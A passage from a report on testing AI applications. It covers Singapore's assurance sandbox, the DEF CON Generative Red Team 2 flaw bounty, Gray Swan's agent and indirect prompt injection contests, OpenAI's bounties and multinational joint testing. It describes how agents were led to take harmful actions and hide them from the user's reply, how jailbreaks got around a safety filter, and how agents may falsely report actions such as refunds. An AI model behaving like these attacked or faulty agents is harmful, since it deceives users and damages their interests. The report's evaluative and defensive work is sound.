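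Finally, the hospital compares the results with its pass marks, breaks them down by topic and reads the failures. Even a chatbot that is 99% accurate is not reassuring if the remaining 1% of its answers would lead to overdoses. Reading the failures may also show that the judge was wrong and the chatbot right. IMDA allows the hospital to adjust a pass mark after seeing the results, even downwards, if it has evidence and documents the change. That is sensible within an organisation, but an outsider who hears only that the chatbot passed cannot tell whether the hospital changed the mark. The hospital should test again after any significant change. It should not rely on the kit for the number of prompts needed to catch rare failures, because IMDA repeats the pilot report's mistake on this point.

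### What Moonshot does

Moonshot, the foundation's toolkit, pairs each set of prompts with a suitable metric and judge, so testers do not have to program the standard tests themselves. For AILuminate's safety prompts, the default judge is LlamaGuard-2-8B, a small safety model that missed fewer unacceptable responses than the alternatives the toolkit's developers considered. To measure how often an application refuses, rather than how often it misbehaves, a tester can keep the prompts and substitute another judge with different instructions. A score from Moonshot is not an official AILuminate grade, which depends on MLCommons' private prompts.

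When IMDA published its guidance in January 2026, the Moonshot toolkit already included AILuminate's safety prompts and a set of prompt-injection attacks from Meta, but IMDA was still developing its benchmarks on Singapore's law, general facts and undesirable content. The hospital could use Moonshot for general safety tests, but its pharmacists would still have to write the questions about doses.

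### The standing Sandbox

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, takes applications year-round. After a deployer or tester applies, IMDA and the foundation assess the application and introduce the two sides, who negotiate their own commercial terms. The pair then has three months to finish the tests and write a case study for publication, according to AI Verify Foundation. The testing firm always runs the tests because the Sandbox has no test environment of its own. The Sandbox's participant guidance mentions plans to pay part of the tester's fee, with preference for work done in Singapore.

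Only the deployer and the tester see the results unless they choose to share them. Regulators may observe, but a participant can keep them out. The deployer ends with a test report and a public case study, but no certificate. When the foundation was asked whether IMDA or a regulator would certify applications, it said only that it did not expect regulators to offer regulatory certainty at this stage.

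By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total apparently includes the pilot's 17 applications, since the latest cohort had 13. One of the 13 is another application from Changi General Hospital, a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis, treatment and doses.

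Some of the most informative published findings come from a Thai case in the same cohort, the test of Jingjai, an assistant that tells staff at KBTG, the technology arm of a large Thai bank, about insurance and financial benefits. Staff write to it in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, or Thai spelled with Roman letters. Vulcan combined 11 threats with 29 attack techniques in all four formats, for a total of 1,276 test cases, and repeated attacks to catch failures that occur only sometimes. AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* reports that attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English. One Thai prompt asked for a fortune-cookie message that included the best shares to buy, and the assistant named some, although KBTG wants it to give facts and no recommendations.

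The difference between Thai and English may be partly due to chance. Each format had 319 test cases. If about a tenth of the attacks succeeded, chance alone could produce a gap of almost five percentage points between two independent sets of that size. Vulcan used identical attacks in each language, which makes the comparison more precise, but the case study gives no success rates, and the foundation acknowledges that the sample was limited. In the pilot, the manufacturer's safeguards had similarly held in English but failed in Chinese.

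Romanised Thai had a lower attack success rate, but Vulcan found that the assistant did not fully understand it, so the lower rate does not show that the assistant was safer in that format. Suppose an application understands half of the attacks in one format and complies with 8% of those, while it understands every attack in English and complies with 6%. Its measured rates would be 4% and 6%, so the first format would appear safer even though the application is more likely to comply with the attacks it understands in that format. Vulcan's preliminary check of the assistant's command of all four formats had not revealed the problem. Testers could guard against it better by pairing each attack with a harmless question of similar difficulty in the same format, and counting a refusal as safe only if the assistant can answer the harmless question. Even in Romanised Thai, one prompt got the assistant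 to start describing how it retrieves information.

Jingjai did well on notorious subjects, such as insults to the monarchy and the border dispute with Cambodia, but it showed bias against people from rural areas compared with people from Bangkok. A tester without local knowledge would probably not have thought to look for this less well-known problem.

### What outsiders can learn from confidential tests

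That finding is a good argument for pairing application owners with outside testers. A common benchmark is unlikely to contain the prejudices of one country, the abbreviations in one hospital's reports or the compliance rules of one bank. In the pilot, AIDX and Synapxe, which runs a public health chatbot in Singapore, concluded that fixed test sets could not capture how such applications behave in context, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025). AIDX has an interest in that conclusion because it sells tailored tests, but the results at Changi General Hospital and KBTG also support it. Confidentiality also encourages owners to take part, since a bank has little reason to let outsiders attack its staff assistant if the score will appear on a public leaderboard.

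The drawback of these pairings is that the public learns little about any particular application. For a job-matching feature on the recruitment site JobStreet, AIDX created about 5,000 candidate profiles to test whether race, gender, language, education or former employer changed the system's description of how well a person fitted a job. AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes the profiles, the scoring and the 44 working days the two companies spent, but does not reveal whether any of those attributes made a difference.

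Publishing all 30 sets of scores would not show how safe such applications are in general. The applications are not a representative sample, because their deployers volunteered and the Sandbox selects applications that add something new to its knowledge. Readers also could not use the scores to rank the applications. *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) reports that Fourtitude, which builds customer service chatbots, and its tester AIDX found an attack success rate hard to interpret without a baseline. If 10% of attacks succeed, the chatbot may be weak or the attacks may be unusually good. It is also unclear how much the results depend on the tester. Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot, but one attacked it while the other simulated ordinary visitors, so neither repeated the other's work. Participants asked for standards under which two testers would reach the same result,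 and Singapore's new scheme to accredit testers may help.

These objections defeat any claim that taking part is evidence of safety. They matter much less to the hospital that commissions the test, because it sees every score and failure. Other builders can also use the lessons without the scores. For example, anyone who extracts facts from medical reports can copy Softserve's checks. Some case studies also disclose failures. One prints a prompt and part of Jingjai's reply, so readers know that Jingjai could give investment advice, but not how often it did.

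The foundation could publish more without deterring participants. A case study could state the pass mark the deployer set beforehand, the number of test cases, and whether the application passed. Each tester could also run the same 200 general attacks alongside its tailored ones and send the foundation only the success rate, which the foundation would publish as part of an anonymous distribution. Fourtitude would then have had its baseline, and the extra work would be small compared with the 50 to 100 hours that many pairs already spend.

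## Bug bounties and public red-teaming contests

In Singapore's Sandbox, one firm tests the hospital's chatbot for an agreed fee, whereas a bug bounty or public contest opens it to hundreds of people and pays only those who find flaws. A bounty may or may not have a deadline. A contest gives everyone the same targets for a few days or weeks and divides a fixed sum among the most successful. Some events mix the two, including the best-documented event, a two-day bounty at a hacking conference.

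### Vulnerabilities, bad outputs and flaws

Participants report three kinds of finding, which differ in the evidence they need and in how the builder can respond.

| Finding | Example in the hospital chatbot | What the participant must show | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | A login fault lets a nurse open the records of patients on another ward | Steps that anyone can repeat | Repair the access check |
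| Single bad output | The chatbot once invents a dose for a child | The question and the answer | Perhaps none |
| Systematic flaw | The chatbot often invents doses for children, although its documentation promises that it never guesses | Many questions and answers, and the promise they contradict | Add the children's guideline, block such questions or change the documentation |

Conventional software usually does the same thing every time, so demonstrating a vulnerability once is enough to prove it exists. A language model makes mistakes at some rate, and its builder knows that. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs citing cases invented by chatbots. Nobody had attacked the chatbots, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts were all harmed. The incidents might have been the expected result of a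 known failure rate, or signs of a deeper problem that the builders should have disclosed. It is impossible to tell which without knowing what the builders intended the chatbots to do.

A flaw report is an argument that a system behaves outside its stated intent or scope. Suppose a hospital chatbot gets 3% of doses wrong. That is a flaw if the builder promised 99% accuracy in the documentation, but not if the builder promised 95%. If the builder ruled out questions about doses, even a correct answer may be a flaw. According to McGregor and colleagues, publishing benchmark scores does not solve the problem, because people can't tell from a score alone which uses the builder expects the system to handle.

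As a result, it is hard to show that a builder who promises little has broken a promise. The host of a bounty should therefore make the builder publish a specific statement of intent before testing starts. The hospital also needs a way to handle dangerous answers that break no promise, since a wrong dose can hurt a patient even if the documentation doesn't mention doses.

### Generative Red Team 2

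DEF CON is a large annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. In 2023, attendees at its first public exercise on generative AI tested several companies' models in timed sessions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined that event and five company exercises. It found that crowds with limited time typically concentrated on harms that were easy to elicit, so harder ones might remain untested.

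In the second exercise, Generative Red Team 2, held in August 2024, the organisers asked participants for flaw reports. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful prompts and answers. The organisers wrote new documentation that set out OLMo's intended uses alongside its benchmark results. They deliberately included unachievable claims that OLMo would support all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard would prevent the harmful ones. They then told a packed room of hackers that none of them would find any flaws. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

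A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports by three criteria. A report had to concern something important (significance), support its argument with data (evidence), and show that OLMo's behaviour contradicted the documentation (consistency). A report of a rude joke might fail on significance, one based on a single bad answer might fail on evidence, and one about poor performance at a task the documentation ruled out might fail on consistency. The Allen Institute, which built OLMo, was therefore helping to judge complaints about its own product, although volunteers took the participants' side in discussions with the panel.

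The event's software recorded every prompt and output, which prevented participants from reporting only the failures. Twelve harmful answers could come from 12 prompts, a failure rate of 100%, or from 400, a rate of 3%, and the panel could tell which from the complete log. In several reports, spot checks of the data contradicted the participant's argument. The prompts were not necessarily representative, though, because participants still chose what to try. Participants also couldn't use the software to mark each output as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their judgements in free text. McGregor and colleagues think a marking tool would have improved the process more than anything else.

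While reading the reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected the WildGuard filter to OLMo more permissively than they intended. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, rather than inserting a refusal itself, so OLMo could still answer. The participants did not know this, and many of their reports reflected it directly or indirectly. Testing OLMo and WildGuard separately would not have revealed the problem, because it lay in the connection between them.

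In another report, a participant with a background in policy research noted that OLMo's very broad statement of intent seemed to include legal advice, and showed that OLMo gave such advice readily and sometimes made things up. The Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in another document, which participants had not seen, and the panel added the disclaimer to the event's documentation. McGregor and colleagues believe this makes it much less likely that responsible users will repeat the lawyers' mistake. But the panel did not change the model, so the disclaimer protects only people who read and follow it.

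Denylisting means ruling out a use after someone finds it unsafe, while allowlisting means naming the permitted uses and ruling out everything else. McGregor and colleagues expect a combination to work best for general-purpose models. Allowlisting suits the hospital better because its chatbot has only a few uses, and a short list of them would give participants something definite to test against.

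### What the organisers paid for

The panel wanted evidence of systematic failure, but many hackers brought single prompts that had produced something harmful. One of them, a security engineer, was frustrated when the panel rejected a series of these. During the first day, the panel introduced two payment levels, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic demonstration.

The smaller payment kept people interested, but it also led participants to mass-produce jailbreaks at $50 each. At the end of that day, the panel stopped paying for jailbreaks alone and required anyone who used them to demonstrate a more general failure. This frustrated the engineer again, but after several conversations with the panel, the engineer won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. The engineer's total of $2,350 was almost a third of all the money paid.

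The change worked because the payment rule affected what was worth looking for. The people and the model were the same on both days. In an invented example, a jailbreak takes ten minutes to write and the panel accepts half of them, so the $50 payment is worth $150 an hour. A systematic demonstration takes five hours and the panel again accepts half, so the $500 payment is worth $50 an hour. A participant who wants money will write jailbreaks until the panel stops paying for them.

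Even so, few participants could have won the larger payment. Excluding the bonus, the panel paid out $6,400, enough for at most twelve $500 awards. If it paid in no other amounts, at most 6% of the 200 reports earned one.

Participants' backgrounds, as well as money, influenced what they reported. Most reports concerned ways around the filter, as one would expect from hackers. Far fewer concerned harmless answers that contradicted the documentation, the category that contains most of a hospital's problems. To find wrong doses, the hospital would have to pay more for reports of them than for reports of offensive replies, and recruit nurses and pharmacists as well as hackers.

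Judging the reports took more effort than the organisers could easily supply. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. The panel made the easiest checks first and returned most reports at that stage because the flaw was insignificant. It most often rejected reports for giving another example of a known type of failure. Panel members also had to decide whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and whether a request was harmful when that depended on the user's reasons. Some content was illegal or taboo in one culture and acceptable in another. The panel could consult legal and other specialists, but it probably coped only because most participants had similar backgrounds and sent in similar reports.

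Reviewing the reports can cost more than the prizes. If two experts each spend half an hour on every report, 200 reports take 200 hours. At $75 an hour, that comes to $15,000, about twice what the participants won. Bugcrowd, the company whose platform handled the reports, normally reduces this work for its clients by filtering submissions according to each person's record. This would have saved the panel time, but a strict filter might also have excluded an unusual report from a newcomer, such as the one on legal advice.

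McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation that cannot assess reports of flaws in a particular use of an AI system should consider prohibiting that use. The advice makes sense for a hospital chatbot, even if it seems harsh. If the hospital has no pharmacist who can assess a report about children's doses, it probably has nobody to check the chatbot's live answers about them either.

### Contests on AI agents

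Software does most of the judging in larger contests. Gray Swan has run several of these contests with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The targets are agents, applications that use tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by sending emails or changing files.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools and released them in four weekly waves. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, whose names they did not know. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to government experts. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. In one interaction, a participant got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records.

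About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the published success rate is 12.7% because the organisers divided by user sessions, and one session could contain many attempts. The rate per session was 5.7% when participants attacked through the chat and 27.1% when they used indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The rate for indirect injection matters more for a chatbot that retrieves documents, especially if outsiders can add to them.

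Gray Swan and its partners devoted a later contest entirely to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of its first round, held in late 2025. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. In most scenarios a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply. The organisers set the pass mark for replies from experience in earlier contests and did not test it on the new data, so some verdicts may be wrong.

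| | Generative Red Team 2 | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect prompt injection, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 495 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Target | One model with a filter | Agents built on 22 models | Agents built on 13 models |
| Judge | Expert panel | Software, with experts for appeals | Software |
| Results | 200 reports | Over 62,000 successful attacks | 8,648 successful attacks |
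| Prize money | $7,400 paid | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per report or success | $37 | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

Automated judging makes the scale in the bottom row possible. Software can check whether an agent made a forbidden payment in each of 62,000 cases, but no expert panel could have reviewed that many arguments. The contests therefore concentrate on failures that software can recognise. OLMo's unclear position on legal advice would have been hard to test this way.

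Success rates in the later contest ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To make the comparison fair, the organisers hid the models' names, shuffled them separately for each participant and made the default choice of model effectively random. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers each. The organisers then reran a selection of successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. Attacks that work on a strong system are therefore more useful for testing other systems than attacks that work on a weak one.

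Some attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model, so a single success in a contest does not always indicate a weakness that can be exploited reliably.

The contest now recurs, with five further rounds between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a sponsor of Gray Swan's contests. In October, Gray Swan launched its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Its targets include the software around the model in agents already on the market, so it comes closer to testing whole applications than the earlier contests did. The company's most recent contest, which ended on 27 November, covered 24 models. Gray Swan lists success rates per attempt from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

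A hospital can use these results to choose a foundation model, but they do not cover its own documents, filters and access rules. It could come closer to testing these by building on the contest's evaluation software, which the organisers have published without most of the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues also offer to run their full set of attacks on request.

### Bounties run by AI companies

OpenAI's view of what belongs in a bounty has changed. It opened its first bounty in 2023, with payments of up to $20,000, but asked researchers to report model safety issues elsewhere. It said these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for risks that might not meet the definition of a security vulnerability.

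| OpenAI programme | Highest payment | What it pays for | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security bounty | $172,000, including bonuses | Security vulnerabilities | Model safety issues, at its launch in 2023 |
| Safety bounty | $7,500 | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks and other breaches of content rules that cause no demonstrable harm |
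| GPT-5 biology bounty, 2025 | $25,000 | One prompt that gets GPT-5 to answer all ten of a set of biological and chemical safety questions | Other models |

OpenAI pays up to $172,000 for a security vulnerability, but only for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is about 23 times the maximum for a safety report, which SecurityWeek gives as $7,500. Researchers who can find both kinds of problem will usually have a financial reason to look for conventional vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) paid more for a single jailbreak than the safety bounty does, but researchers had to apply to take part.

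The safety bounty's rules limit the work of judging reports. To earn the maximum, a report must describe a severe problem that occurs consistently and recommend clear steps to fix it. The rules also exclude most jailbreaks, so OpenAI avoids the volume of submissions that overwhelmed the $50 tier at DEF CON. The remaining problems look much like the discrete, fixable bugs that OpenAI had in mind in 2023. A slight but consistent bias in an assistant's advice would be harder to fit into the programme, although OpenAI considers other reports case by case if they show a direct path to harm and a specific remedy.

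OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks an agent to work at least half the time. This is easy to demonstrate for a dependable attack, because one that worked less than half the time would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding in five out of five attempts. But the rule excludes less reliable attacks that are still dangerous. An attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of hijacking at least one of ten independent targets, and a criminal can easily send it to thousands.

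The programme covers OpenAI's own products. A nurse who found that a hospital's chatbot invented doses would need to report it to the hospital or the software firm, even if an OpenAI model had generated the answers. The hospital should therefore have its own channel for reports, with a safe harbour for people who test in good faith.

### Inferring quality from the number of flaws

The number of flaws found in a contest depends on how hard participants looked. A critic who cites a high count as evidence that a product is bad may therefore be wrong, as may a vendor who cites a low count as evidence that it is good.

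Suppose a product has N flaws, and an hour of testing finds any given one with probability d. After h hours, the expected number of flaws found is

N(1 − (1 − d)^h).

Suppose d is 1% for two hospital chatbots. The first has 20 flaws and receives 500 hours of testing, which should find nearly all of them. The second has 60 flaws but receives only 20 hours, which should find about 11. Judged by the number of flaws found, the second chatbot would look almost twice as good as the first, even though it has three times as many flaws.

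Attackers' skill changes d. In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. When the organisers selected strong attacks from the contest and tried one per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, because the attacks were better and not because the models had got worse. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. One set of figures on Gray Swan's tracker covers 4,508 red-teamers, of whom only 1,179 ever succeeded. If a few of the best participants had spent the contest on a different model, both models' results might have changed noticeably.

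Many successful attacks may also exploit only a few distinct flaws. In the first indirect prompt injection round, one person wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models and may all have exploited the same weakness. Dziemian and colleagues report that successes on every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and conclude that even the stronger models remain vulnerable under sustained attack. That conclusion is fair, but the rise does not show that participants kept finding new flaws. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so repeatedly rewording one attack would produce the same pattern.

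The conditions of the test can also inflate the count. Participants in that round could see the agent's conversation with its user and knew exactly which action to provoke, advantages a real attacker often lacks. At DEF CON, the organisers had written documentation that no model could live up to, and the same model would have had fewer flaws if they had made more modest claims.

The vendor's argument from a low count needs even more support, because the prizes may have been too small to attract good testers, the rules may have excluded the most likely failures, or the testers may have had the wrong expertise. A hundred hackers who know nothing about medicine could test the hospital chatbot for a weekend and never notice that it halves the dose of a common drug.

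Changes in success rates over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. When Gray Swan's first contest opened in September 2024, participants could usually jailbreak even the strongest models within about a day. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that AI companies have since made their models substantially more robust. He also said that attacking agents takes more technical expertise, so fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A lower success rate could therefore reflect more robust models or a smaller pool of capable testers willing to take part. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, partly to keep that pool from shrinking.

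Comparisons within one contest are more reliable because the participants, scenarios and payment rule are the same for every model, and the organisers can check how evenly participants spread their effort. The 17-fold gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is good evidence that Opus resisted these attacks better, but not that it was safe to deploy. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use. Comparisons within a contest can also be skewed when a model enters late. OpenAI's o3 joined the Agent Red Teaming Challenge after participants had had weeks to develop their attacks, which may have made it look weaker than it was.

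To interpret a count of the flaws reported in its own chatbot, the hospital would need to know how many hours people spent testing it, what they knew about medicine and about attacking chatbots, and which kinds of findings the host paid for and which it excluded. It would also need the number of distinct flaws after duplicates were merged. Planted faults can test a crowd's skill just as they test a firm's. The overlap between testers' findings can help estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered.

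### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk of generative AI comes close to security theatre, a visible precaution that reassures people without making them much safer. In the six exercises they studied, the organisers often had broad goals such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and the testers' skills, time and access varied greatly. Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only half the cases and followed no common reporting standard. A regulator who hears that a company has red-teamed its product therefore learns very little. Feffer and colleagues do not object to red-teaming itself, and acknowledge that companies may do more in private than they disclose.

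Defenders of public contests reply that fixed tests go out of date. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, makes this case in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Real attackers keep adapting to each defence, so a system can resist every known attack and still fail against a new one. Contest participants adapt in the same way, and their attacks can improve later tests. CAISI helped to analyse the first indirect prompt injection round and receives its data, so it is not neutral, but the reruns support its point about reusing attacks.

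*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for recruiting widely. It covers the red-teaming in NIST's ARIA pilot, which was open to all US residents, and a Singapore challenge on cultural bias that involved nine countries and languages. As the test of Jingjai suggested, finding such bias takes local knowledge. The legal-advice report at DEF CON is a modest example of the benefit of wide recruiting, since it came from someone who was not trying to get around the filter.

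These replies work well for contests with a defined threat, common targets and published numbers of attempts. They do not help a vendor that advertises only that 500 hackers tested its chatbot. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what level of risk is acceptable, who must fix the problems and how to tell whether the fixes worked. The organisers of Generative Red Team 2 addressed some of these questions. They published every change to the documentation, and the reports went to the developers of OLMo and WildGuard. Finding out whether later versions fail less often would take another test.

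Before inviting testers, the hospital could name a pharmacist with the authority to block questions about children's doses as soon as a report justifies it. It could also plan to retest after each repair with the prompts that exposed the flaw and new ones on the same subject, since a builder can easily fix the reported examples without fixing the underlying flaw.

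## What shared tests leave uncovered

Most of the flaw reports on OLMo at DEF CON described ways around its filter, so the organisers learned much less about its ordinary answers. Every shared test has gaps like this. Coverage is the share of an application's relevant risks, uses, users and components that a set of tests reaches. A hospital can look for gaps along six dimensions: these four, how hard the attackers tried, and how long ago the test took place.

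| Dimension | In the hospital chatbot | A gap that a common test might leave |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Wrong doses, leaked names, biased advice, harmful content | Wrong doses, if the test covers only harmful content |
| Uses | Looking up a guideline, calculating a dose, checking the roster | Calculations |
| Users and languages | Nurses, junior doctors and temporary staff, with several first languages | Anyone who does not write fluent English |
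| Components | Model, instructions, retrieval, filters, tools | Everything except the model, as in AITE's three image tasks |
| Adversary effort | Anyone from a curious colleague to a criminal with weeks to spare | Attacks that take more than one message |
| Time | Every change after the test | Everything after the day of the test |

Routine tests fall especially far short of the effort adversaries can make. In Gray Swan's first indirect prompt injection round, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts, according to NIST. A tester who tries 300 attacks on the hospital chatbot makes about a thousandth as many.

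Each added dimension also multiplies the number of combinations to test. Suppose the hospital cares about 6 risks, 4 languages, 5 groups of users and 3 levels of tool permission (the chatbot may only read, may act once a person approves, or may act alone). That makes 6 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 360 combinations. A typical test of 300 cases cannot cover them all, and if the cases are drawn at random, repeats will leave about 156 combinations untested. Passing a single case also proves little about a combination. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below 1% in every combination would take about 300 cases in each without a failure, or 108,000 in all. Adding three levels of attacker effort would triple that.

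Nobody will run such a test, so the tester has to choose which cases to include. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, recommends mapping all the categories first and then picking cases from each. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values. Here, 30 well-chosen cases are enough to do so, because the two longest lists, risks and user groups, make 30 pairs. With these cases, the tester could find that the chatbot leaks names in Malay, but could easily miss a leak that happens only in Malay, for temporary staff, when the chatbot can act alone.

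### The same score, with and without a payment tool

Tool permissions deserve more of the tester's attention than the other items on that list. Two applications in the hospital's billing office could be built on the same foundation model and both answer patients' questions about their bills. Each could get 297 of 300 questions right on a shared test, a score of 99%, even though one can only answer questions and the other can also send refunds.

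For the first application, the score describes most of what it does, provided the test questions resemble real ones. If it misstates the refund policy, a clerk can still correct the mistake before any money moves. For the second, the test leaves out the most important function, issuing refunds. Even with a score of 99% on questions, the application might often pay the wrong patient, pay twice because the first attempt timed out, obey an instruction hidden in an invoice, or report a refund that it never sent.

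The score is still useful for judging the second application. A model that misreads the refund policy when answering will probably misread it before paying, so a low score is a good reason to reject both applications. A high score is a much weaker reason to accept the second. Even if the 99% reliability carried over to every step of a refund, a refund with ten independent steps would succeed only about 90% of the time.

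*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy, from single fixed answers to continuous planning, action and learning, and warns that behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit as autonomy increases. Testers therefore need a different set-up for an agent, with a payment system that accepts orders without moving money, invented patients, a person or program to play the customer, and a log of every tool call the agent makes. They should also make the tools fail, since a real payment system will sometimes time out or return nonsense.

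The judge then has to look at what the agent did. Singapore AISI suggests checking the sequence of tool calls if the agent must follow a fixed procedure. If the agent can choose its own route, the judge should check milestones and the final state of the records, because several routes may be correct. The hospital should test each permission level separately. It should also ask the agent for a refund above the agent's limit and see whether the payment system blocks the refund, since a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions depends on the model following them.

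### Joint tests across languages and countries

The best evidence of what a shared test misses comes from governments that have tried to run one together. NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first tested one foundation model before its initial meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this trial as a proof of concept. Two larger exercises followed. All three were mainly meant to improve testing methods, so their results are rough guides to the models' safety.

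In the second exercise, the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using up to 699 prompts per language about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Human annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within roughly 10% to 15% of the English results.

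An English test would thus have predicted the average fairly well but some of the details poorly. Against jailbreaks, at least one model's rate of acceptable answers dropped to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages, with a gap between English and the best language of about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. A host therefore cannot estimate results in other languages by testing in English and subtracting a fixed amount for each.

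The automated judge's accuracy also varied by language. It disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. It often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Even a correctly translated prompt could fail to test what it was meant to. Canada's institute noticed that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a valid test under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

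In the network's third exercise, published in July 2025, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates of about 33% to 57% for the larger agent and 14% to 35% for the smaller. Only the larger agent did better in English. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 percentage points, so chance may explain many of the differences between languages.

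These pass rates also combine unsafe behavior with lack of ability, because an agent that could not complete a harmless task was counted as failing. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, partly because of problems with the simulated tools. For example, a mock version of GitHub's search rejected a common search syntax that the agents kept trying to use. Two automated judges disagreed with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient.

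A separate part of the exercise used two sets of hacking puzzles. The institutes varied the agents' instructions, tools and randomness settings, but the choice of puzzle set affected success more than anything else. This suggests that hosts of shared testbeds should take more care over choosing tasks than over fine-tuning settings.

### One set of tasks in two environments

Two members of the network, Singapore and Korea, published a smaller exercise that comes closer to testing applications. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office and customer service tasks, such as handling a refund or booking a flight, none of which involved an attack. Each institute built its own environment, with working email, calendars and databases, and ran each task ten times with each of three agents. The table gives the share of runs that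 met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Agent | Singapore's six tasks, run in Singapore | The same tasks, run in Korea | Korea's six tasks, run in Singapore | The same tasks, run in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Agent B's result on Singapore's tasks fell from 58.3% to 35.0% when the environment changed. It was fully safe in at least 98% of runs in both environments, so the drop came from completing fewer tasks correctly. The other five pairs differ by less than five percentage points, but similar averages can include large differences on individual tasks. On a task about welcoming new employees, Agent C succeeded in 80% of runs in Korea's environment and at most 40% in Singapore's. A hospital that cared about that task would have reached different conclusions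 from the two tests. Both institutes also used the same model to judge the runs and to play the customer, so any bias in that model would affect both sets of results.

The exercise also shows why a test of actions needs separate scores for correctness and safety. In one task, a pushy customer with a late delivery asked for confidential details about the supplier. In Singapore's environment, Agents A and C met every correctness criterion in all their runs, but none of those runs was fully safe. An agent can also seem safe only because it never got far enough to do damage. In Korea's runs of its own tasks, 19.1% of the safety criteria could not be applied to Agent C, usually because it had not taken the relevant step. Baek and colleagues leave such criteria out of the safety score and report how many there were.

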